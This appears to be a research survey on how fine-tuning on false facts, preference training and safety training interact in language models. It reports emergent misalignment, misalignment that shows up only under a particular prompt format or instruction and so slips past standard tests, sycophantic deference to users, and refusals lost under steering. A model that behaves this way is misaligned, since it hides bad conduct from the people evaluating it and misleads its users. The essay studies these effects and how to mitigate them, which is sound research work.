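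The explanation still has gaps. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured eight character traits in Qwen's internal activity and found that dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased most as the answers got worse. But when they used the same traits to screen the single-fact datasets before training, they could not tell which version would cause more misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* explains the spread of misbehavior without characters. A model can learn to misbehave only in the trained subject, but misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution, so training tends to find it. The two accounts are compatible, because a ready-made character could make the general solution efficient.

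### Reversing the change

Correct data can quickly undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, so accurate statements about health improved the model's conduct on unrelated matters. Some other kinds of misconduct did not fully return to their original levels after further training, and the researchers did not report the same test on models trained on wrong advice.

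The standard questions may also miss misalignment that remains after further training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test but were about ten times as common, at 0.41 per cent, when the prompt asked for answers in a coding format.

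Training on wrong trivia answers had a larger hidden effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself, with an instruction in the prompt to answer trivia incorrectly. The trained model showed no misalignment when the prompt asked for right answers instead. When they restored the original instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to the standard questions, which were not trivia, were misaligned. A developer who tested the model without that instruction could wrongly conclude that the false training data had not changed its values.

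### Honest mistakes and new facts

Real training data contains many errors, but most come from people who were trying to be right. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material that included poor solutions to mathematics problems and code with real security flaws. Among the resulting models that remained coherent, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were misaligned. The persona explanation would predict this, since an honest mistake is little evidence of a bad character. When they mixed deliberately wrong answers with good ones, misalignment appeared only once about 25 per cent of the health answers or 75 per cent of the code was bad, though the toxic persona feature became more active at 5 per cent.

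Training a model on correct updates could also cause misalignment. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the minimum wage is 14 dollars, and the legislature then raises it to 15. Training examples that give 15 dollars contradict what the model knows, just as a falsehood would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that an update might cause misalignment if the model learns to state the new fact without believing it. They recommend testing whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it. They did not test real events from after a model's training. A coherent explanation of what had changed would probably help, as coherent explanations did with their false facts. Retrieval avoids this risk, because the model can read in its prompt that the law has changed.

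## Whether facts and values are separate inside the network

The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o affects the model's conduct but not its accuracy. If facts and values were separate throughout the network, a developer would have a better chance of training one without changing the other.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. The lists are updated from layer to layer by attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which transform each token's list separately. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

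Researchers can look for truth in this space by giving the model true and false statements, recording its activations at the end of each one, and subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a direction, $t$, and a statement with activations $h$ gets the score $t\cdot h$. Suppose each statement's activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then $t = (2, 0)$. A new statement with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, which is higher than the score of 4 at the midpoint between the two averages, so this simple classifier, called a probe, labels the statement true.

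Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and patching replaces some of them with activations recorded from a different input.

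### The same models before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with post-trained ones. They first used patching to locate the models' factual knowledge. They recorded a model's activations on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They then gave it the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and swapped in the recorded activations at one token and one layer. If the model's output moved from false towards true, that location carried knowledge the output depended on. They repeated this for every token and layer to map where the model carried that knowledge.

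Post-training hardly changed the maps. In the Llama family, the correlation between the maps from before and after it was about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Mistral's correlations were nearly as high, except on one set where the fine-tuned version labeled most false statements true. The maps are coarse, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest. They also patched activations from one version of a model into another. Activations from the pretrained version almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

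The truth direction also stayed much the same after post-training, but the refusal direction, calculated from harmful and harmless requests, did not. The table shows how well directions from the pretrained Llama worked in the fully post-trained version.

| Test on the post-trained model | With its own direction (%) | With the pretrained model's direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a truth probe on statements about cities | 94.7 | 95.9 |
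| Accuracy of a truth probe on scientific statements | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction | 100 | 8 |

It is unsurprising that the refusal direction changed, since the pretrained model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests and post-training is partly meant to teach refusal. How much it changed depended on the training. A different version of Llama had only supervised fine-tuning, and the pretrained model's refusal direction still made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests.

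Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons cause the changes in confidence that follow post-training. These neurons control how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens without changing their order. The models had largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with similar strengths, so these neurons do not explain the changes.

The test statements were simple, such as "The otter is a mammal" and "Seventy-eight is larger than seventy-three." The model only had to judge them true or false, and no user pressed it to accept a wrong answer. Llama's final version had also been through several stages of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. The comparison shows that simple facts stay in place inside the network, but a model could keep a fact and still stop stating it.

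### Attention heads involved in both errors and refusals

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found much less separation. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and measured how often it gave unsafe replies to two sets of harmful requests.

| Strength of steering towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
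|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Mild steering had little effect on safety or accuracy. The weakest steering slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score, and the next level raised it only 1.2 points above the original. Stronger steering improved accuracy more, but refusals collapsed.

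To explain this, the researchers scored each attention head on how much it favoured wrong answers over right ones, and on how much it favoured refusals over harmful replies. They report a notable overlap between the heads that contributed to errors and those that contributed to refusals. In a further experiment, they confirmed that the shared heads helped the model refuse. Steering towards truthfulness had reduced the influence of both groups.

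Strong steering can disrupt a model generally, which may explain some of the loss of refusals. A few of the published replies open with garbled words such as "I'm'd". Steering equally strongly in a random direction would show how much of the effect was specific to truthfulness. The paper also defines truthfulness partly as not withholding harmless information, so the definition itself is in some tension with refusal.

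### Separate directions, shared components

Both findings can be right, because a single component can write along two separate directions. Suppose the network represents truth along a direction $t$ and refusal along a direction $r$, each of length one and at right angles to the other. An attention head adds

$$a\,(2t + 3r)$$

to the activations, where $a$ is how active the head is. It therefore contributes $2a$ to the truth score and $3a$ to the refusal score. If something halves $a$, both contributions halve, even though $t$ and $r$ are still at right angles. A researcher who compared the directions would call truth and refusal separate, and one who examined the heads would call them entangled.

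Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found this arrangement in real models, though for agreement with users instead of refusal. Pandey ranked the attention heads in 12 open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to right and wrong answers stated by a user. The top heads in the two rankings were mostly the same. In Llama 3.1 70B, 57 of the top 72 heads were shared, compared with about one expected by chance. Many of these heads also responded to whether the model agreed with a user's opinion on a contested question, but they wrote that information in a different direction, whose cosine similarity to the factual direction was below 0.14 in absolute value.

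The same study shows that training can change how often a model endorses falsehoods without removing the components that respond to them. Llama 3.3 70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training. It agreed with users' false answers 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the older model, yet the two tasks still shared 51 of its top 72 heads. In another pair of models, direct preference optimization made sycophancy 3.6 times as common but left the relationship between the two rankings almost unchanged.

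Pandey also switched off the shared heads. In Gemma 2 2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging statements true or false only moved from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also held steady, but at 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing, so that result adds little support for the conclusion.

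### Do truth probes detect truth?

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something else that usually accompanies truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject. For example, training text often links Barack Obama with Chicago. A model can use that link to answer correctly that Obama lived there, or wrongly that he was born there, and its activations may look much the same in both cases.

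The researchers put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If the output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it drew on learned links with the subject. They classed all other errors as unassociated.

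They then tested how well different signals distinguished correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives Llama's results as AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe of activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
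| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views don't indicate whether a particular answer is true, yet they did nearly as well as the probe on unassociated errors, so much of the probe's success there could come from recognising familiar subjects. The probe's score of 0.69 on associated errors suggests that activations contain some information about truth beyond familiarity, but not enough for a reliable test.

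This also weakens the evidence that post-training preserves a representation of truth. Du and colleagues tested their truth probes on six sets of mostly plain, affirmative statements. The true versions of these statements usually join words that often occur together, such as Paris and France, so a probe that detected familiar pairings could do well. Negated statements would be a harder test, because "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true but joins an unfamiliar pair.

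In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe how a truth direction could arise. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because the accuracy of the text so far helped predict what came next. A direction learned this way would partly represent how reliable a source is, which would fit the persona explanation of emergent misalignment.

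There may also be more than one truth direction. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that error detectors trained on one skill did not generalise to all others. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared the directions for correct answers on science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA. In two small models the directions were almost at right angles, and in a third they partly aligned. The paper has since appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its conclusions may have changed. If the 2026 result holds, Mahmoud and colleagues may have used TruthfulQA to strengthen a different kind of truthfulness from the one Du and colleagues measured with simple facts.

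Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and specialised directions can exist together, which reconciles some of these results. They trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical acts. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe trained only on facts could therefore help to tell ethical acts from unethical ones. This is the most direct sign in these studies that facts and moral judgments share a representation.

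The ethical examples were uncontroversial, such as telling a jury the correct information, so the probe may have responded to what people normally expect or approve of. After removing the general directions, the researchers also found directions that worked for only one kind of statement. Steering a smaller Llama model along most of these specialised directions made it slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on factual questions, while steering it along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore not rely on a general truth direction when it answers, even though researchers can read one from the network.

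### Does sycophancy have its own representation?

If a user insists that the minimum wage is 14 dollars when it is really 15, the model may give in whether or not it represents the claim as false. Studies that seem to disagree about sycophancy have often measured different parts of this process.

Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, so the resulting direction mostly reflects whether the model detects a mistake. In the shared heads, this direction was fairly similar to the one for false statements, with cosine similarities from 0.43 to 0.81 across models.

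In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) instead compared replies in which a model abandoned a correct answer with replies in which it held firm. In a small Gemma model, the direction for giving in had little in common with a truthfulness direction: their average cosine similarity was −0.22, and 32 per cent of the most informative attention heads were the same for both. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma's answers more accurate but did not stop it giving in. Steering against sycophancy reduced the share of correct answers abandoned from 40.7 to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and from 51.7 to 25.0 per cent in a small Llama model.

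Ying and colleagues also found that their probes for ordinary truth did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic replies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Truth and sycophancy overlapped more in the pretrained models. A probe trained on four kinds of truth, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training can therefore leave the direction for simple facts in place and still change how it relates to sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour.

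Together, these results suggest that models represent a user's error much like any other false statement, and represent giving in to the user separately. Consistent with this, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic and genuine agreement pointed in almost the same direction in early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but diverged in later ones.

If a developer wants to train values without affecting facts, it also matters whether the network represents giving in on facts (factual sycophancy) and giving in on opinions (opinion sycophancy) the same way. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that this depends on the model. In Gemma 3 12B, the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on factual sycophancy detected opinion sycophancy with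 a score of 0.91. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity was −0.11 and the score was 0.61. The separation in Llama was still incomplete, since steering with the opinion direction changed factual sycophancy by 11 percentage points, compared with 22 for the factual direction.

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found that three proposed forms of sycophancy produced very similar text but could be told apart using a model's activations. Testing only the replies could therefore miss a difference that affects how the model responds to further training.

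### What internal separation would mean for training

Separate directions would reduce cross-effects without ruling them out. Take the attention head that writes $a(2t+3r)$, and let its activity be $a = w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the head's input and $w$ is a set of weights. Suppose a training step of size $\eta$ raises the refusal score on a harmful request with input $x$. The step adds $3\eta x$ to $w$. On the question about the minimum wage, with input $x'$, the truth score then changes by

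$$2 \times 3\eta\,(x\cdot x') = 6\eta\,(x\cdot x').$$

The change is zero only if the head's inputs on the two prompts are at right angles. If training instead altered what the head writes, it would add a multiple of $r$ to the head's output, and the truth score would not change because $r$ is at right angles to $t$. The separation of the directions therefore protects accuracy when training adjusts the weights that determine what the head writes, but not when it adjusts the other set, and ordinary training adjusts both.

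Even when accuracy and refusal share attention heads, training one does not necessarily affect the other. Training can change a head's output or compensate for a change elsewhere, and Mahmoud and colleagues themselves propose fine-tuning that protects refusal features. How much accuracy changes depends on the training data and how far training moves the weights.

These studies also cover only some of what counts as values. They mostly examine refusal and agreement with users, and none locates a model's stance on an issue such as raising the minimum wage. A network could represent refusal separately from factual knowledge and still mix its economic beliefs with its views on policy.

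If a model still stores a fact after preference training but no longer states it, a developer may be able to restore the correct answer without teaching the fact again. But a truth probe is a poor way to check for damage, because it might still classify "The city of Paris is in France" correctly while the model agrees more often with users who get the wage wrong. The developer would need to compare the model's answers before and after training, both when the user asks neutrally and when the user insists on the wrong figure.

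## Whether the cross-effects can be removed

To support the view that developers can separate accuracy training from values training, a remedy must reduce a cross-effect and preserve most of the intended effect. Researchers have proposed remedies for sycophancy, false claims, overconfidence and lost refusals, and have tested most of these remedies in training.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

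Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount, $\lambda$, from the reward of every reply that endorses a user's false belief. The right amount follows from their account of how optimization amplifies agreement. As before, $k$ is the strength of optimization, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ among agreeing and correcting replies. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-k\lambda}$, so agreement stays at its starting rate when

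$$m_1 e^{-k\lambda} = m_0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

In the earlier example, confirming the 14-dollar wage received a reward of 1, correcting it received 0.5, and training with $k = 2$ raised agreement from 30 to 54 per cent. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5 for confirming the wage, so both kinds of reply receive 0.5 and agreement returns to 30 per cent.

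Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that do not increase agreement, this one is the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced. Every agreeing reply loses the same amount, so a polite correction keeps its full advantage over a curt one. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so the model still confirms the wrong wage 30 per cent of the time, as it did before preference training.

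The penalty can differ from the gap in average reward. In the earlier example with one exceptionally clear correction in ten, the gap is 0.7, but the right penalty is 0.4 with $k = 0.5$. With $k = 2$, no penalty is necessary because training already reduces agreement. Since calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This controls only the average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts.

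To apply either version, a developer must know during training which user beliefs are false and must detect whether a reply endorses them. Suppose the developer's records are out of date, so the developer treats the user's correct figure as false. If the base policy confirms the figure 90 per cent of the time, the rewards in the example would raise this to 96 per cent, but the penalty would keep it at 90. Endorsement is also hard to detect when a reply conveys it only through emphasis, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

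The proof shows that the penalty is optimal in theory, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the replies chosen by best-of-$N$ sampling less sycophantic.

### Training models to resist pressure

Mohsin and colleagues tested an agreement penalty in training, as one of five parts of the reward. They used group relative policy optimization, in which a model writes several replies to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

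Simpler remedies that teach a model to defer less to users may also make it defer less to reliable sources, as happened with Claude Opus 5 in the experiment described earlier. To avoid this, the researchers used their pairs of opposing documents in training and rewarded replies under pressure that stayed close to the model's reply to the same document without pressure. A model that repeated one answer regardless of the document would score badly whenever the document changed.

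On an outside test with forms of pressure not used in training, the method reduced sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points when users suggested a wrong answer. But without safeguards during training, the model drifted towards short, evasive replies, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. The "factual correctness" part of the reward compares each reply with the answer the model gives without pressure, so it protects accuracy only when that answer is right.

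Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid the need to know which beliefs are false. They ask a model the same true-or-false question many times, with the same pressure from a user. Each reply gives an answer and predicts what share of the other replies will answer "true". The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for eliciting honest answers from people when nobody can check them. It favours answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

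$$\text{information score} = \log\frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{predicted share}}.$$

Suppose the statement is "The minimum wage is 15 dollars" and the user insists that it is false. If 40 per cent of the replies say "true" but the share predicted in the replies was only 20 per cent, "true" scores $\log(0.4/0.2) \approx 0.69$ and "false" scores $\log(0.6/0.8) \approx -0.29$. Training then favours "true", whereas a majority vote would have favoured "false" because most replies agreed with the user. The reward also includes a term for accurate predictions, and without that term the method did not reduce sycophancy.

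With the full reward, the share of answers that the model changed under pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. These results matched those of training on the correct answers, but the method used considerably more computing power than methods that learn from labelled data. The reward also depends entirely on the model's own answers, so if the model's own answer is that the wage is 14 dollars, the method does not train it to give a different one.

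*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has the same limitation. It trains a model to respond to a prompt containing irrelevant cues, such as a user's guess, as it would if they were absent. One version matches the model's written replies and the other matches its internal activations. Matching replies gave better protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, while matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

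### Rewarding accuracy and quality together

Developers can also reward accuracy directly, but this may damage other qualities people like in the replies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions that call for long answers. During training, an automated checker split each reply into claims, searched Google for evidence and counted the claims that the evidence supported. In some versions of the training, a judge model also compared the reply's overall quality with that of a reference model's reply.

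The table shows how different rewards affected the results. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims (% of all claims) | Supported claims per reply | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and amount of detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
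| Accuracy and overall quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Training on accuracy alone made replies less helpful, and rewarding detail reduced helpfulness further. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had little other information about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Direct preference optimization on pairs chosen for accuracy reached nearly the same accuracy, 67.8 per cent, but a win rate of only 37.8 per cent.

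The combined reward requires a developer to decide how much accuracy to trade for quality. If $F$ of a reply's $T$ claims have support, the best version pays

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + 0.1\,J,$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the reply and 0 otherwise. A reply with 40 supported claims out of 50 that wins the judge's approval earns 0.884. A reply with 45 out of 50 that fails to win it earns 0.882. The weight of 0.1 therefore makes the judge's approval worth five unsupported claims in a reply of this length. No document can tell a developer whether that is the right price.

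The checker alone ran on 32 specialised processors. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may learn the checker's quirks. They used a different version of the checker for the final test but did not have people verify the results. The win rate measures only general helpfulness, so the experiment does not show whether training changed the model's refusals or its stances on contested issues.

Other papers report similar problems and remedies. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, explains that a model can reduce a penalty based on its share of false claims without correcting any of them. If 2 of its 10 claims are false, it can halve its error rate by adding 10 true but trivial ones. The developers therefore apply the full penalty only once the model does well enough on the medical task itself. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference reward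 model to a factual checklist to keep answers readable.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler method, passing or failing each reply as a whole after checking it against retrieved documents. This lowered a general quality score by 1.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for rewards that gave partial credit. On short questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of false answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent, while its accuracy held steady when it had to give its best guess. The model seems to have learned to abstain more often without losing knowledge, as predicted earlier for a higher penalty on errors.

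### Restoring calibration

Xiao and colleagues repair calibration after preference training. They fine-tune the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, which makes it less confident in its wrong answers. Ma and colleagues instead intervene during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence as a number. One reward applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and another only to the confidence tokens.

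The confidence reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches a target. The target combines whether this answer was correct with how often the model answered the same question correctly across several attempts. If six of eight attempts are correct and the two parts have equal weight, the target is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.875$ for a correct attempt and $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ for an incorrect one.

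| | Fine-tuning after preference training | Separate rewards for answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Xiao and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| Model | Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Confidence measured | Probability of the answer's letter | Number stated in the reply |
| Calibration error | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.435 → 0.128 |
| Accuracy (%) | 62.3 → 64.1 | 46.4 → 60.8 |

The two columns can't be compared directly because the models, questions and measures of confidence all differ. Only the first method repairs a model that has been through preference optimization. Much of the rise in accuracy in the second column comes from training on mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning also provides that training, but it left the error in stated confidence at 0.372.

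Fine-tuning preserved most of what preference training had achieved. On one standard test, the Tülu model's replies beat GPT-4o's 22.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent before fine-tuning. In direct comparisons with their earlier versions, two of the four models did better and two did worse. The differences were slight except for Olmo 2, which won 62 per cent of the time. Calibration improved less on a dataset not used in the fine-tuning, where the Tülu model's error fell from 0.121 to 0.069. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant did equally well on that dataset, but much worse on Olmo 2.

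Raising accuracy further made calibration harder. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on the text of the questions, its accuracy reached 83.4 per cent but its calibration error was 0.090, despite an extra penalty for miscalibration. They argue that above some level of accuracy a model cannot be perfectly calibrated, though they do not know how to calculate that level for a given model. They tested only multiple-choice questions, so their method may not help with the confidence a chatbot expresses in ordinary prose.

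In the other method, calibration error doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell from 60.8 to 57.3 per cent when Ma and colleagues stopped separating the two rewards. Both rewards still update the same weights, so separating them does not rule out interference. Computing either reward also requires knowing the correct answer, because the model's confidence target depends on how often it was right.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

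Since some attention heads contribute to both errors and refusals, training a model on new tasks can weaken its refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method to prevent this. They first use harmful prompts and wrong answers to find the shared heads. With a sparse autoencoder, they then pick out the features of those heads that relate to refusal but not to error. At each training step, they remove the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the space $S$ spanned by those features:

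$$g_{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g),$$

where $\Pi_S(g)$ is the projection of $g$ onto $S$. This resembles the earlier calculation for protecting accuracy, but here the protected outcome is refusal.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, using either clean data or data containing 10 per cent harmful instructions with harmful replies. The table compares their method with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights.

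| Version | Average task accuracy (%) | Unsafe replies, AdvBench (%) | Unsafe replies, StrongReject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, clean data | 76.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Protected, clean data | 75.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, partly harmful data | 75.4 | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| Protected, partly harmful data | 73.6 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

With clean data there was little damage to prevent, since 2.9 per cent of AdvBench's 500 prompts is only about 14 replies. The partly harmful data was a harder test, in which the method prevented most of the damage but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. The method requires a trained sparse autoencoder and a set of harmful prompts (200 in this experiment), so it may be impractical for large models.

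The experiment also does not show that the method can undo the severe loss of refusals that the same researchers caused by steering a model towards truthfulness. Removing selected directions from training updates does not always work either, as Nadaf found with emergent misalignment.

### Safety training with search

Safety training may fail to carry over to retrieval because its examples contain no documents. To address this, Zhan and colleagues trained a search agent on a mix of 79,168 factual questions and 12,204 potentially harmful requests. The agent earned a reward for answering factual questions correctly. On harmful requests, it earned a reward for replies that were safe and still offered some help, such as general legal information. A smaller reward favoured safe search queries and penalized unsafe ones.

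The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B. The first column of harmful replies comes from a broad set of 919 harmful requests.

| Version | Harmful replies, broad set (%) | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT (%) | Correct answers, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 39.2 |
| Search, no further training | 29.1 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| Search, trained only for correct answers | 32.4 | 36.3 | 54.9 |
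| The same, with unsafe documents removed | 31.7 | 35.2 | 55.1 |
| Search, trained for correct answers and safety | 2.2 | 0.2 | 54.9 |

Joint training nearly eliminated harmful replies and kept the full accuracy gain on TriviaQA. Filtering out unsafe documents had very little effect, which supports the earlier finding that documents need not be harmful to weaken refusals. Joint training worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, where harmful replies to the broad set fell from 51.4 to 14.3 per cent.

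Some of the improvement came from searching less. The agent trained only for correct answers searched on 73 per cent of the requests in the broad set, while the jointly trained agent searched on 22 per cent. The reward for helpfulness kept the jointly trained agent from simply refusing. Without that reward, harmful replies stayed rare, but the average helpfulness of safe replies fell from 2.69 to 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 4.

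This is good evidence that a model can combine search with reliable refusals, but it does not prove that missing documents were the original problem. The jointly trained agent became safer than the same model was without search, so the extra safety training probably helped in general. A fairer test would train another copy of the model on the same harmful requests without search, then add search. Zhan and colleagues tested accuracy on trivia and similar questions, which would not show whether the agent had started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

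Maskey and colleagues try to correct that opposite error by adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers, steering it towards regions associated with safe replies that are not refusals. They report that the model refuses fewer harmless questions when some retrieved passages are harmful, and still refuses harmful requests.

### Coordinating the training signals

Most of these remedies give one mechanism information about the outcome the other was supposed to handle. The agreement penalty adds information about which beliefs are false to preference training. The best reward for factual accuracy includes a judge of overall quality, and the safer search agent learned from harmful requests as well as factual questions. These methods reduce cross-effects by coordinating the training signals rather than by keeping the mechanisms separate.

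Mathematically, removing the part of a training step that damages accuracy requires knowing which direction damages accuracy, and a developer needs factual questions with known answers to find that direction. The Bayesian Truth Serum and consistency training do not need known answers, but they can only help a model give answers that match its existing beliefs.

### Would two models avoid the problem?

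A developer could try to avoid the coordination by training one model only on facts and another only on preferences. Preference training could not then change the fact model's weights, and an auditor could inspect that model's answers before the other model used them. Scientist AI follows a similar plan, although its values are in the Scaffold's written rules.

In the wage example, the value model could still change the advice through its choice of queries, even if all the fact model's probabilities were accurate. Suppose the fact model correctly estimates a 20 per cent chance that a higher minimum wage would cause heavy job losses within one year and a 40 per cent chance within five. With the legislator's earlier utilities, the rise has an expected utility of 4 on the one-year figure and −2 on the five-year figure. The system therefore recommends the rise if the value model queries only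 the one-year risk, and opposes it if the value model queries only the five-year risk.

Someone must also decide which sources the fact model should trust. If its developer rewards claims that a search engine's results support, the model will learn to agree with those results, including their mistakes. Training on facts alone does not guarantee political neutrality, since the truth-trained reward models described earlier still leaned left on most topics.

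Separate models can also lose useful information. Ma and colleagues tested a small separate model that estimated confidence from the main model's token probabilities. It could not reduce the main model's accuracy, because it never changed that model's weights. But its calibration error was 0.271, compared with 0.128 when they trained one model to state its own confidence.

The system must put its findings into words. If the fact model gives an 80 per cent probability that the wage is 15 dollars, the reply could give the percentage, call the figure likely or state it as certain. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the model that writes the reply was trained on ratings that favor confidence and agreement, it may leave out the uncertainty or even confirm a user's figure of 14 dollars. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare the replies with the fact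 model's answers and penalize any mismatch, which would make factual accuracy part of preference training again.
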